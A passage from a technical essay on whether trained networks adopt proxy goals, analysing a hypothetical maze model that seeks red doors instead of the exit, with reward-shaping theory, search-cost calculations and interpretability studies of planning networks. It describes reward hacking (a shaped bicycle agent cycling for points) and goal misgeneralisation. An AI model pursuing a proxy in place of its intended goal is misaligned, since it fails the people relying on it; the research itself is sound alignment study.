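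A well-known theorem supports the objection. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied reward shaping, which means giving a learning agent extra rewards to guide it towards its goal. Careless shaping can change what the agent should do. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. If it also gets 3 points for every move towards the goal, it gains 2 points by moving forward and loses only 1 by moving back. Each round trip gains it 1 point, so its best policy is to go back and forth forever. Randløv and Alstrøm saw something similar in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

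The solution is to take the points back when the bicycle retreats. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and let the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action taken and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. (This $F$ is the shaping reward, not the outside measure above.) Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such a reward never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward can change them in some environments.

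The reason is easiest to see without discounting, when $\gamma = 1$. Along a route through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_H$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because all the potentials in between cancel. Every route from the entry to the exit therefore gets the same total bonus, and the best route stays the best. The bicycle now loses 3 points for going back, so a round trip costs it 2 points overall, just as it did without the bonus.

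The paper also has an example that looks much like Harth's maze. An agent has to pick up numbered flags in order and then go to a goal, and its potential rises with the number of flags it has collected. Potentials of this kind can greatly reduce learning time without changing the goal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several learning methods, such potentials affect learning in the same way as starting with different estimates of how good each action is.

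Red doors could serve as the flags. The model would still make some mistakes in unfamiliar mazes. Suppose it plans only 10 cells ahead, a red door is 8 cells away in a dead end, and the next door on the route to the exit is 12 cells away. The model may well go into the dead end first, but it would then come back and continue to the exit, whether or not the exit was red.

A chess program that can't calculate to the end of the game estimates how good the position is at the point where it stops. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis proved that adding such an estimate to an agent's plans is equivalent to shaping its reward with a potential. If limited planning depth is the agent's only problem, an accurate estimate solves it completely, and no change of reward can do better. The agent that could see the worm but not plan far enough could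 therefore have kept its goal of eating and used a good estimate of its distance from the worm.

The agent that couldn't see the worm had a different kind of limitation. It already planned far enough ahead, but with a mistaken picture of its environment. The 1999 theorem applies to mistaken pictures too, so a potential based on what the agent observed would not have changed its choices. Its improvement from fewer than two worms to about 14,900 required either a real change of reward or a better memory.

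Sorg and colleagues found a similar difference in small mazes with pits, using agents that planned by sampling some of the possible futures. Agents with freely adjusted rewards did better than agents with the best estimates the same training method found. Sampling introduces errors throughout a plan, and an estimate added at the end cannot easily correct them.

A model can often use a proxy for guidance without adopting it as its goal, but that doesn't explain why training would produce such a model. In Harth's training mazes, the exit is always the last red door on the route. A model that seeks only red doors and a model that also keeps the exit as its final goal therefore output the same routes. The second model does a little more work, such as checking whether each cell is the exit. If the score counts time, the second model scores slightly lower. Otherwise, the two tie.

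Unless the task ends automatically, a model that doesn't represent the exit could reach it and then search the rest of the maze for another door. A test for the exit would save that time by letting the model stop. But the exit is always a red door in training, so the quickest model applies the test only at red doors. If the exit of a new maze is a plain opening, that model passes it without testing it.

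Misleading training mazes would give the model a better reason. Suppose that keeping the exit as the final goal costs $c$ units of time in every maze and saves $L$ units in each maze where the doors mislead. If such mazes make up a fraction $p$ of the training set, keeping the exit is worthwhile when

$$pL > c.$$

With $c = 1$ and $L = 200$, anything more than one misleading maze in 200 is enough.

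Harth's door-seeking model is therefore less secure than a comparison with depth-first search for the exit suggests. Its advantage over a model that uses the doors but keeps the exit as its goal is only $c$ per maze, and a few exceptions could reverse it. Even then, training would have to reach the better model through a series of small improvements, and that model's higher score does not guarantee that such a path exists.

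## When does searching breadth-first for the next door beat searching depth-first for the exit?

Harth's two models differ in both their target and their search order, so the door-seeking model's lead could come from seeking doors, from its search order, or only from the two together. We can find out which by comparing all four combinations of target and search order.

In a tree maze, depth-first search visits the same cells whether it is looking for the exit or for the next door. No dead end in Harth's training mazes contains a door, so a search that takes a wrong turn continues until it reaches the last cell of that branch.

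Breadth-first search benefits from doors because, when it reaches one, it can drop all the side branches after exploring only a little way into each.

### A worked maze

Suppose the path from the entry to the exit takes 42 steps and has a door every 3 steps, so the exit is the fourteenth door. A dead-end corridor of $L$ cells branches off every cell of the path, including the entry but not the exit, which makes 42 corridors. At each junction, depth-first search is equally likely to try the corridor or the path first. We count each visited cell once and leave out the entry.

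Depth-first search visits the 42 cells of the path and, on average, all of half the corridors:

$$42 + \frac{42L}{2} = 42 + 21L.$$

Breadth-first search for the exit visits every cell within 42 steps of the entry. It has time to go $m$ cells into a corridor that begins $m$ steps before the exit, unless the corridor ends sooner, so the count is

$$42 + \sum_{m=1}^{42} \min(L, m).$$

A model that searches breadth-first for the next door runs 14 searches, and the same sum applies to each with 3 in place of 42. If the corridors have at least 3 cells, each search visits 3 path cells and 3 + 2 + 1 corridor cells, or 9 in all.

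| Search order | Target | Cells visited, $L = 20$ | Cells visited, $L = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | Exit | 462 | 84 |
| Depth-first | Next door | 462 | 84 |
| Breadth-first | Exit | 692 | 125 |
| Breadth-first | Next door | 126 | 112 |

When dead ends are long, searching breadth-first for the next door instead of depth-first for the exit cuts the work by almost three quarters. Changing only the target doesn't reduce the work, and changing only the search order increases it. When dead ends are short, depth-first search for the exit beats Harth's door-seeking model.

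The depth-first figures are averages. In the maze with long dead ends, a depth-first search visits anywhere from 42 to 882 cells, depending on luck. To visit fewer than 126 cells, it can enter at most 4 of the 42 corridors, which happens about once in 35 million tries.

The door-seeking model's count assumes that a search starting from a door doesn't spread back the way the model came, since it never needs to in training. If every new search spreads backwards too, and we count repeated visits, the first search still visits 9 cells but each of the other 13 searches visits 15. The total is then 204, which is still far below 462. But a model that saves time by never searching backwards would do worse outside training than the one described earlier, because it couldn't get out of a dead end after following a red door into it.

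### How long the dead ends must be

Let $d$ be the number of steps between doors. For each step along the path, depth-first search visits on average $1 + L/2$ cells. If the corridors are at least $d$ cells long, breadth-first search for doors visits

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}\right) = 1 + \frac{d+1}{2}.$$

The door search therefore wins when

$$L > d + 1.$$

Depth-first search always wins when corridors are shorter than $d$, so this condition covers every case. With a door every 3 steps, the two methods tie at $L = 4$, where both visit 126 cells. The condition also applies when the exit is the only door. In that case $d$ is 42, and breadth-first search wins only if the dead ends are longer than 43 cells.

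The "plus one" comes from counting every cell that is as far away as the door. If the search stops as soon as it reaches the door, it visits on average half of the other cells at that distance, and the condition becomes $L > d$. If each search also spreads backwards, the door search in the worked maze beats the exit search only when the dead ends are at least 8 cells long.

The comparison also depends on depth-first search choosing blindly at junctions. Suppose it enters a corridor first only with probability $q$. It then visits $1 + qL$ cells for each step of the path, and the door search wins when

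$$qL > \frac{d+1}{2}.$$

With $L = 20$ and a door every 3 steps, a depth-first search that goes wrong one time in ten also visits 126 cells. So a model that learned to recognise most dead ends from how the junction looks could match the door-seeking model while still searching for the exit. It could learn this only if the training mazes contain such a cue.

Few mazes are this regular. Dimitrov and Minchev (2024), in *BFS versus DFS for fixed-level targets in ordered trees*, worked out the average for random trees with $n$ edges, where an edge corresponds to one step between neighbouring cells. They chose the target at random from the nodes that are $\ell$ steps from the start. For large trees, breadth-first search is faster on average if and only if

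$$\ell \leq 0.789\sqrt{n}.$$

The worked maze with long dead ends has 882 edges, which puts the threshold at about 23 steps. The exit is 42 steps away and the next door is 3, so the theorem would predict that depth-first search is faster for the exit and breadth-first search is faster for a door, which matches the direct count. The theorem is less reliable for the maze with short dead ends. The first door there is within the threshold of about 9 steps, but depth-first search reaches it after 6 cells on average and breadth-first search after 8. Unlike a typical random tree, this maze has no large side branches where depth-first search can lose a lot of time.

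### How far apart the doors are

The number of cells visited rises quickly as the doors get farther apart. These are the counts for breadth-first search with dead ends of 20 cells:

| Steps between doors | Doors, including the exit | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 84 |
| 3 | 14 | 126 |
| 7 | 6 | 210 |
| 14 | 3 | 357 |
| 21 | 2 | 502 |
| 42 | 1 | 692 |

A single door halfway along the path saves breadth-first search 190 cells but still leaves it behind depth-first search, which visits 462.

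The doors also have to be spaced fairly evenly. Suppose 13 of the maze's 14 doors are on the first 13 cells of the path and the last is the exit, 29 steps farther on. The first 13 searches visit 2 cells each and the last visits 419, 445 in total. Nearly all of the advantage over depth-first search is gone, although the number of doors is the same.

The general result for such intermediate targets, or subgoals, comes from Richard Korf's "Planning as Search" (1987). Suppose every state offers $b$ new choices and the goal is $D$ steps away. Breadth-first search then examines about $b^D$ states. If $k$ evenly spaced subgoals, counting the goal itself as the last, divide the route into equal stretches, the search examines about

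$$k\,b^{D/k}.$$

With 3 choices per step and a goal 12 steps away, there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, paths to search. Four evenly spaced subgoals reduce this to $4 \times 3^3$, or 108.

If the distance between subgoals stays fixed at $d$, the total is $(D/d)\,b^d$, which grows only linearly with the length of the route. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Knoblock, 1991) derives this kind of reduction, from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, for problem solvers that work at several levels of detail, and identifies assumptions sufficient for it.

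Subgoals save much less work in the worked maze than Korf's formula might suggest, because the maze's side corridors don't branch again. If the corridors are long enough, the number of cells within $D$ steps is $D(D+3)/2$, which grows roughly with the square of the distance rather than exponentially. Dividing the route into $k$ stretches then divides the work by at most about $k$. A midpoint subgoal had a similar effect in a small grid in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), where it reduced the number of states breadth-first search visited from 49 to 26. For A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next, one subgoal reduced the number from 28 to 13.

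Subgoals don't help in every environment. In one of the graphs that Correa and colleagues took from earlier psychology experiments, no single subgoal made breadth-first search efficient enough to be worth using.

Harth's maze also comes with its doors, whereas other systems have to produce their own subgoals. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021) describes a system in which a neural network proposes a state some steps ahead as a subgoal. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, breadth-first search then fills in the moves. Nearby subgoals are easier to reach but leave more of the planning to do. With subgoals 4 steps ahead, filling in the moves took less than 1% of the run time. The share of puzzles solved kept improving as the researchers increased the distance to 10 steps, but the computation needed for the breadth-first search "quickly becomes unacceptable".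 On Rubik's Cube, results were best at 4 steps.

### Depth-first search with a limit

Knoblock's *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* (1990) compared how much breadth-first and depth-first search gain from breaking up a problem. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Knoblock's program solved simplified versions of the puzzle and used their solutions to guide the full one. This reduced the work exponentially for breadth-first search. Depth-first search gained less, and its gain depended on how often it had to back up.

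In a tree maze, ordinary depth-first search gains nothing, because it continues past the depth where the next door could be. Limiting the depth fixes that. If the doors are always 3 steps apart, the search can turn back after 3 steps, so it needs to enter only the first few cells of each corridor.

In the worked maze, a depth-first search with this limit enters half the corridors within reach, so each stretch takes on average 3 cells of path and 3 of corridor. The total is 84 cells when the dead ends are long and 77 when they are short. In each maze, that is fewer than for any method in the table of four combinations. Dimitrov and Minchev found a similar advantage in random trees. When the target's depth is known and proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, a depth-first search with the right limit takes half as long as breadth-first search.

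A depth limit also helps a model that searches for the exit, but less. If the exit is always 42 steps away, the limit reduces the count for long dead ends from 462 to 367, because the search no longer has to finish the corridors near the exit.

If the spacing of the doors varies, the model can try a limit of 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on until it finds a door. This method, called iterative deepening, repeats some work, but with a door every 3 steps and long dead ends it still needs only 182 visits, including the repeats. Harth's door-seeking model doesn't have to search breadth-first, because any method that tries nearby cells before distant ones can use the doors to avoid long dead ends.

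Iterative deepening also appears in a study of how people choose subgoals. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022), 806 participants learned to navigate networks of eight locations and then said which locations they would use as subgoals. Among the theories that derive subgoals from some principle, the one that best predicted their answers assumed that people choose subgoals to reduce the work of an iterative-deepening search. A simple rule of thumb, preferring locations that lie on many shortest paths, predicted the answers even better.

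This is some evidence that how much computation a search takes influences which subgoals a real learner adopts. It is weaker evidence about proxies, since the participants still had to reach the destination. In Correa and colleagues' models, the final goal also remains available as a target throughout, so their solver resembles the one that uses red doors for guidance and keeps the exit as its goal.

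### Cells, steps and memory

Cells visited are a good measure of time for a program that handles one cell after another. A program that can handle many cells at once may take far fewer successive steps, and what it has to remember is a separate cost again. In the maze with long dead ends, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Cells visited | Successive steps | Most cells held in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
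| Depth-first for the exit | 462 | 462 | 61 |
| Breadth-first for the exit | 692 | 42 | 692 |
| Breadth-first for each door in turn | 126 | 42 | 48 |

Breadth-first search takes 42 steps whether it looks for the exit directly or goes door by door, if it handles all cells at the same distance together. The exit is 42 moves away, and the direct search extends one move farther with each step. The 14 door searches take 3 steps each and must run one after another. Going door by door avoids visiting 566 cells, but the direct search visits those cells at the same time as others, so skipping them saves no time.

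The memory figures include breadth-first search's record of how it reached each cell. Depth-first search needs to store only its current route and which turns it has tried. The door-seeking model can erase its record at every door and keep only the finished part of the route.

Doors would save successive steps if the model searched all the stretches at once. A model that receives the whole maze as a picture can start a search from every door. After 3 steps, each search has found the neighbouring doors. The model can then join neighbouring stretches in pairs, which reduces 14 pieces to 7, then 4, then 2, then 1. The whole search takes about 7 steps instead of 42. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, found the same kind of improvement for groups of problem solvers, where working on parts of a problem concurrently reduced the complexity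 from linear to logarithmic.

But a parallel program may not need doors at all. It can repeatedly fill in every cell that has only one open neighbour, except the entry and the exit, until nothing changes. In a tree maze, this leaves only the path from entry to exit. It takes 20 steps in the maze with long dead ends and 2 in the maze with short ones. When dead ends are short, this is quicker than searching all the door stretches at once, and it works wherever the doors are.

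### What does training charge for?

Harth's training objective is to find a shortest path "as quickly as possible", without specifying how to measure speed. The door-seeking model has a clear advantage if training penalizes each cell visited, but Harth's version of the model has no advantage over breadth-first search for the exit if training penalizes successive steps.

An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers uses the same amount of computation on every maze. Visiting fewer cells doesn't make it finish sooner, so its score doesn't improve. For such a network, the implicit time penalty that Hubinger and colleagues describe is a limit on successive steps, because each layer needs the previous layer's output.

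Suppose, for simplicity, that each layer can carry out one step of a search. A 50-layer network could run either of the breadth-first searches in the table, and speed would give training no reason to prefer one. A 24-layer network could run neither, but it could fill in the dead ends. In the maze with long dead ends, a 12-layer network could do none of these, but it could still search all the door stretches at once. So a shallow network could come to rely on the doors without any explicit reward for speed, because it has too few layers for the other methods. It would have to run a different algorithm from the one Harth describes.

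Limited memory could have a similar effect. A network that works through the maze over many time steps has to store its progress in a fixed number of values. Breadth-first search for the exit may need more memory than the network has, while a search that starts over at each door needs much less.

Developers can also penalise computation explicitly, and Correa and colleagues (2020) mention two ways they have done so. Jinnai and colleagues (2019) penalised the number of iterations in dynamic programming, a method that repeatedly updates its estimates for the states of a problem. If each iteration updates all the states together, the penalty depends on the number of successive steps rather than the number of cells. Harb and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for switching between subtasks. A penalty like that would count against the door-seeking model, which has to switch 13 times on the way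 to the exit.

The 2022 study by Correa and colleagues comes closer to Harth's objective. Its formula subtracts both the length of the route and the run time of the search from the score. For an algorithm that handles one state at a time, the formula favours doors whenever they reduce the number of states visited.

A language model that reasons in words before it answers also does much of its work in sequence. If it writes down each cell it visits, a penalty on the length of its reasoning is roughly a penalty on the number of cells visited. Such a penalty would favour the door search in mazes with long enough dead ends. It would also favour skipping the written search if the model could find the route without it.

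Unlike a penalty, a fixed limit on length matters only when the model reaches it. In the worked maze with long dead ends, a depth-first search exceeds a limit of 500 cells in about 32% of attempts, and the door search never does. If the limit is 1,000 cells, both models always finish and get the same score. A generous limit therefore provides no reason to prefer the door search, however much computation that search would save.

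### Loops and detours

The counts so far are for mazes without loops. *A Topological Approach to Meta-heuristics* (2015) analyses the expected run times of both search orders, and treats the number of different routes to the same place as a separate factor, alongside the depth of the goal and the number of branches. It also distinguishes searches that record where they have been from those that don't. In a maze with loops, a program without such a record can explore the same cells repeatedly.

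Depth-first search does worse in a maze with loops, because the route it finds may no longer be the shortest. The door-seeking model still finds a shortest route if all the doors lie on one shortest path to the exit. Every part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path between its ends, so the next door along the path is also the nearest unvisited one.

In a maze with loops, it is fairer to compare breadth-first search for the doors with breadth-first search for the exit. In an open grid without walls, $2D(D+1)$ cells lie within $D$ steps of the start, excluding the start. If the exit is 12 steps away, breadth-first search covers 312 cells. A door at the midpoint reduces this to 168, and a door every 3 steps reduces it to 96. These figures include searching backwards and count repeated visits, so doors can save a lot of work even without the assumption made for the corridor maze.

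Some kinds of search don't benefit from a midpoint. Correa and colleagues (2022) also tried a random walk, which wanders from cell to cell until it happens to reach its target. Making it reach a midpoint first slowed it down, because a random walk in an open grid can easily reach the goal without passing through the midpoint. In a tree maze, a door on the only path to the exit makes no difference, because the walk has to pass through it anyway.

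A model that goes from one subgoal to the next also needs a way to avoid going in circles. Without a memory of visited doors, a model that always heads for the nearest other door could go back and forth between two doors forever. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) rules out such loops in its definition, which gives each state a set of permitted subgoals and forbids any chain of subgoals from returning to a state it has already passed through. Unlike Harth's door-seeking model, the paper's search procedure also stops if it finds the final goal, even when that goal isn't the next subgoal.

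Even a sensible order of subgoals may not make a problem easy to solve. Korf called subgoals serializable if a solver can achieve them in some order without undoing an earlier one. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) shows that problems with this property can still need exponentially long solutions. The doors in a tree maze are serializable, since going on to the next door doesn't undo the visit to the last, but the solver can still spend most of its search on a long gap between two doors. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) adds that committing to a fixed order of subgoals can lead to a worse solution, or to none, unless the solver can go back and try alternatives, which takes more time.

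When a door lies off the shortest path, the model has to weigh a longer route against a shorter search. Let $\lambda$ be the price of visiting one cell, measured in steps of the route. Going by way of the door scores better if

$$\lambda \times (\text{cells saved}) > \text{steps added}.$$

In the open grid, suppose the door is one cell to the side of the midpoint of a straight route. The model searches 7 steps to the door and 7 more to the exit, so its route is 14 steps instead of 12, but it visits 224 cells instead of 312. The door is worth using if $\lambda$ is more than 2/88, or about 0.023. If the door is two cells to the side, the model visits only 24 fewer cells and takes 4 more steps, so $\lambda$ has to exceed 1/6. If the door is three cells to the side, the two searches visit 360 cells in total. Both the search and the route are then longer, so the door isn't worth using however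 much weight $\lambda$ gives to computation.

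## Do trained networks search, and in what way?

Harth compares two models that both search, and the discussion so far has relied on that assumption. But training could produce a network that solves mazes by rules of thumb instead of searching, and then it would not matter which of the two searches takes less computation.

### When search pays

Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of when training should produce a searcher. It is the one that appeared earlier in connection with time penalties, where the optimisation power available in each situation is

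$$T(x) = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As before, $P$ is the number of bits of optimization available in training, $N$ is the number of kinds of situation, and $f(x)$ is the number of those bits needed to produce a model that can itself do $x$ bits of search.

The simplest case is a constant price of $c$ bits of training per bit of search, so that $f(x) = cx$. Then

$$T(x) = \frac{P}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right)x,$$

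and more search helps exactly when $N > c$. Below that point, training should spend nothing on search. Above it, training should spend everything on search, up to whatever limit the model's computing power sets. With $P = 1{,}000$ and $c = 50$, the totals are:

| Kinds of situation ($N$) | All spent on rules | Half on each | All spent on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
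| 200 | 5 | 12.5 | 20 |

The model seems to predict a searcher when a maze generator almost never repeats itself, because $N$ is then enormous, and this prediction assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. But mazes have a lot in common, and a rule such as "don't enter a passage that is visibly closed" works in all of them, so training has to find it only once. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions and point out that $N$ depends on how finely one divides up the environment.

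Red doors are one feature that mazes can share. If there is always a door within three cells of a junction, searching for doors takes little compute, but the search can also be unnecessary, because a network that can see three cells into each passage could just take the passage with the door. That network would follow red doors into dead ends as Harth's second model does, but without searching.

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument, from compression, applies even if training uses only one maze. A list of every turn in a long maze takes a lot of information to store, while a general path-finding program stays the same length however long the maze gets. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, training on one maze might produce a program that solves all mazes.

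### Does gradient descent select for search?

Ivan Vendrov objected in 2022 that gradient descent does not favour short programs in this way. Human programmers often write a short program that tries many candidates, because their time is worth more than the computer's. Training a neural network instead looks for the weights that give the best results within fixed limits, which in Vendrov's illustration are 50 successive steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search uses steps and memory that could have gone into a better policy, and being short gives it little or no advantage under gradient descent.

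Vendrov used "search" to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. He made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as navigating randomised mazes. Harth's training mazes differ because the doors are a regularity in every one.

Part of the answer to Vendrov is that search needn't be so wasteful. johnswentworth (2022) pointed out in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that people planning a trip to the grocery store start with their tightest constraint, their calendar. They find a free hour and then pick a shop near where they will be, rather than listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Much of the work goes into reducing a big problem to smaller ones. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might go through Sacramento, and the procedure that finds the whole route can also find the part to Sacramento.

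Vendrov commented on that post that it had substantially changed his mind, and that he now expected training to produce a search guided by estimates, like A*. He thought the point about reusing one procedure on its own subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, and not to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. He still rejected the compression argument, because training usually favours small weights, which are not the same as a short program. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, said he had some mathematics hinting that the two might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov said this would be a crux for him if it held up.

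They also disagreed about what counts as search. Vendrov's definition depends on how many candidates a program evaluates, whereas johnswentworth describes a general-purpose search as something that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. *Searching for Search* concludes that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

For the red-door maze, the definition in terms of goals is more useful because it suggests a test. If we can give a network a different target and the same machinery finds a way there, the network's target is separate from its search procedure. It then makes sense to say that training produced a working search procedure with the wrong target. If the two can't be separated, "it is searching for red doors" may be only a convenient description of what the network does.

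### Searching from everywhere at once

Transformers can learn to search, at least on a small scale. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on networks of one-way connections between numbered points. The input listed the connections, a start and a goal, and the transformer had to name the next point on a path to the goal. They measured a problem's difficulty by its *lookahead*, the number of steps the model must search to find the goal. A lookahead of 1 is trivial, and a lookahead of 20 means following the branches for 20 steps before choosing the first move.

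The researchers gave six-layer transformers 883 million training examples each. What a transformer learned depended heavily on how the examples were generated, as these accuracies on new problems show:

| Training examples | Ordinary random graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random graphs | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
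| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Long lookaheads are rare in ordinary random graphs, so the first transformer saw few of them. In the balanced examples, all lookaheads were equally common, and the researchers had also removed regularities that a transformer could have used as shortcuts. Tests on ordinary random graphs alone would have shown no difference between the three transformers.

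To find out how the successful transformers worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, which control how much information passes from one position in the input to another. They recorded which changes affected the answer and traced what information each important connection depended on. The algorithm they identified starts from every point at once. For each point, the transformer keeps a set of other points reachable from that point. If point 3 is in the set for point 1 and point 5 is in the set for point 3, the next layer adds point 5 to the set for point 1. In the best case, the distance covered doubles with every layer.

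This pattern appeared in 92% to 99% of the problems at each level of difficulty for the transformer trained on lookaheads up to 20, and in at most 5% for an untrained transformer. The trained transformer had more layers than the task required, so it didn't have to merge the largest sets available, and it didn't always do so. This is probably why the version trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle a lookahead of 14 but failed at 20.

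Red doors would be of little use to such a network. If each layer doubled the number of steps covered, six layers would cover up to 64 steps, enough for the 42-step path in the previous section's worked maze. Searching between neighbouring doors first and then joining the 14 stretches would also take six layers, two for the stretches and four for the joining.

Saparov and colleagues gave their transformers the goal as part of every input, which makes it easy to separate from the search. Anyone can type in a different goal, and the same layers will find the way to it. But because the goal is given, the experiment can't show which of two targets a network would adopt if they always coincided. Harth's models have to learn their goal from the training mazes.

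Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned to search fell almost to zero as that size grew towards 50 points. On graphs of up to 31 points, they tested transformers with between 0.9 million and 60.4 million parameters and found no clear relation between the number of parameters and the amount of training needed. They infer that scale alone will not produce robust search, although they allow that much larger models might behave differently. I would give that caveat more weight than the inference, because even their largest transformer was small compared with most language models.

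### Filling in dead ends

A network trained on actual mazes seems to have learned a method that neither of Harth's models uses. Arpit Bansal and colleagues built the network in 2022. It takes a picture of a maze, with the start in green and the end in red, and paints the path between them white. It is recurrent, so it can work on a larger maze by running the same layers more times. It was trained only on loop-free mazes of 9 × 9 cells.

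Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested it on mazes of up to 99 × 99 cells. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 mazes they tried at each size. When they added loops to the mazes, its accuracy fell rapidly. Its mistakes came from leaving the loops in its answer, although a shortest path never contains one.

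Dead-end filling, the parallel method from the previous section, makes the same mistake, because a loop has no dead end to fill. Knutson and colleagues ran this algorithm and the network on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The outputs agreed 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

The network doesn't match dead-end filling perfectly, however. In every training maze, the start had exactly one open neighbour. When the researchers allowed the start to have more, the network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling still solves these mazes. The network had come to depend on the start having only one open neighbour.

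Training put some pressure on this network to work quickly, because it scored the network's output after a random number of iterations. This favors methods that need few successive steps, and dead-end filling often needs fewer than breadth-first search. Dead-end filling also doesn't benefit from doors along the route, so in this case pressure for speed would not necessarily lead a network to rely on them.

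It is debatable whether dead-end filling is a search. The network compares no candidate routes, but it does accept different targets, because moving the green and red squares changes which path survives. The criterion can't be changed separately, because nothing in the algorithm represents "shortest path". The algorithm keeps whatever isn't part of a dead end, which is the shortest path in a loop-free maze but may not even be a single path in a maze with loops. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the network's behaviour in mazes with loops could be goal misgeneralisation, but it looks more like a method used outside the conditions it works in, since the network's answer doesn't competently achieve any other goal that one would naturally name.

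Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with loops, which removed the networks' dependence on mazes being loop-free. Raising the parameter that controls how common loops are from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved overall accuracy. But the new networks performed less well on larger mazes, and the researchers couldn't match their behaviour to any known algorithm.

### Planning from both ends

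The most detailed evidence of planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has 1.28 million parameters and learned by trial and error, without any built-in planning procedure. It has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move.

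Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network stores its plans in a form that people can read directly. Some of its internal values form grids that correspond to the board, and many of these grids represent a direction of movement. A high value at a square in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will later move right. Separate grids hold moves for the near and the distant future, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

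The researchers tested whether the network uses these grids. Erasing what 59 of them had carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 grids the researchers had classified as unrelated to paths reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path grids chosen at random. Editing the grids for boxes and for the player made the network choose a different move in 88.1% of attempts.

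The network builds a plan from both ends. It marks a few squares next to each box and target, then extends these path fragments a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases it, so another path can replace it. This has the same effect as backing up from a dead end in depth-first search. If two paths remain for one box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

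In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every move, so it should prefer short paths, and it usually does. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the values along a path fall as the path gets longer. The preference comes from how the plan grows. Fragments of a shorter path generally meet sooner, and the network tends to choose the first path that connects. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

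"First to connect" is thus a proxy for "shortest", and it takes little computation because the network never has to measure a path. This proxy is built into how the search runs, rather than being a target of the search like the red doors. The targets are easier to separate from the search, because they enter as marked squares and the same mechanism extends paths from them wherever they are. Someone who looked inside this network for its complete objective would find where the boxes should go, but not the bias toward getting them there quickly.

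In the 2026 slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present the network as a concrete example of a learned optimiser. They define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network loosely meets this definition because it holds competing paths and selects among them. Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, and this network does so for only part of its objective.

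The slides also describe how the network gets more time to compute. Early in a level, it often walks in circles before it touches a box, and each extra move gives it another nine layers of computation. Solving a level earns 10 points and each move loses 0.1, so an extra move is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a solution by more than 1 percentage point, ignoring the smaller rewards for individual boxes. A network can therefore benefit from taking extra moves to compute more, even when each move is penalized. This is another reason why the effect of Harth's "as quickly as possible" depends on exactly what training penalizes.

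### Predictable is not the same as planned

A network's internal values can be used to predict where an agent will go even if they don't represent a plan. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent agents to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 × 96 cells, with predators, water and patches of food that run out. Training didn't reward planning, but it did require the agents to keep track of their position. The agents first explored in loops from their starting point and later moved more directly between patches they had found. A decoder could predict an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal state.

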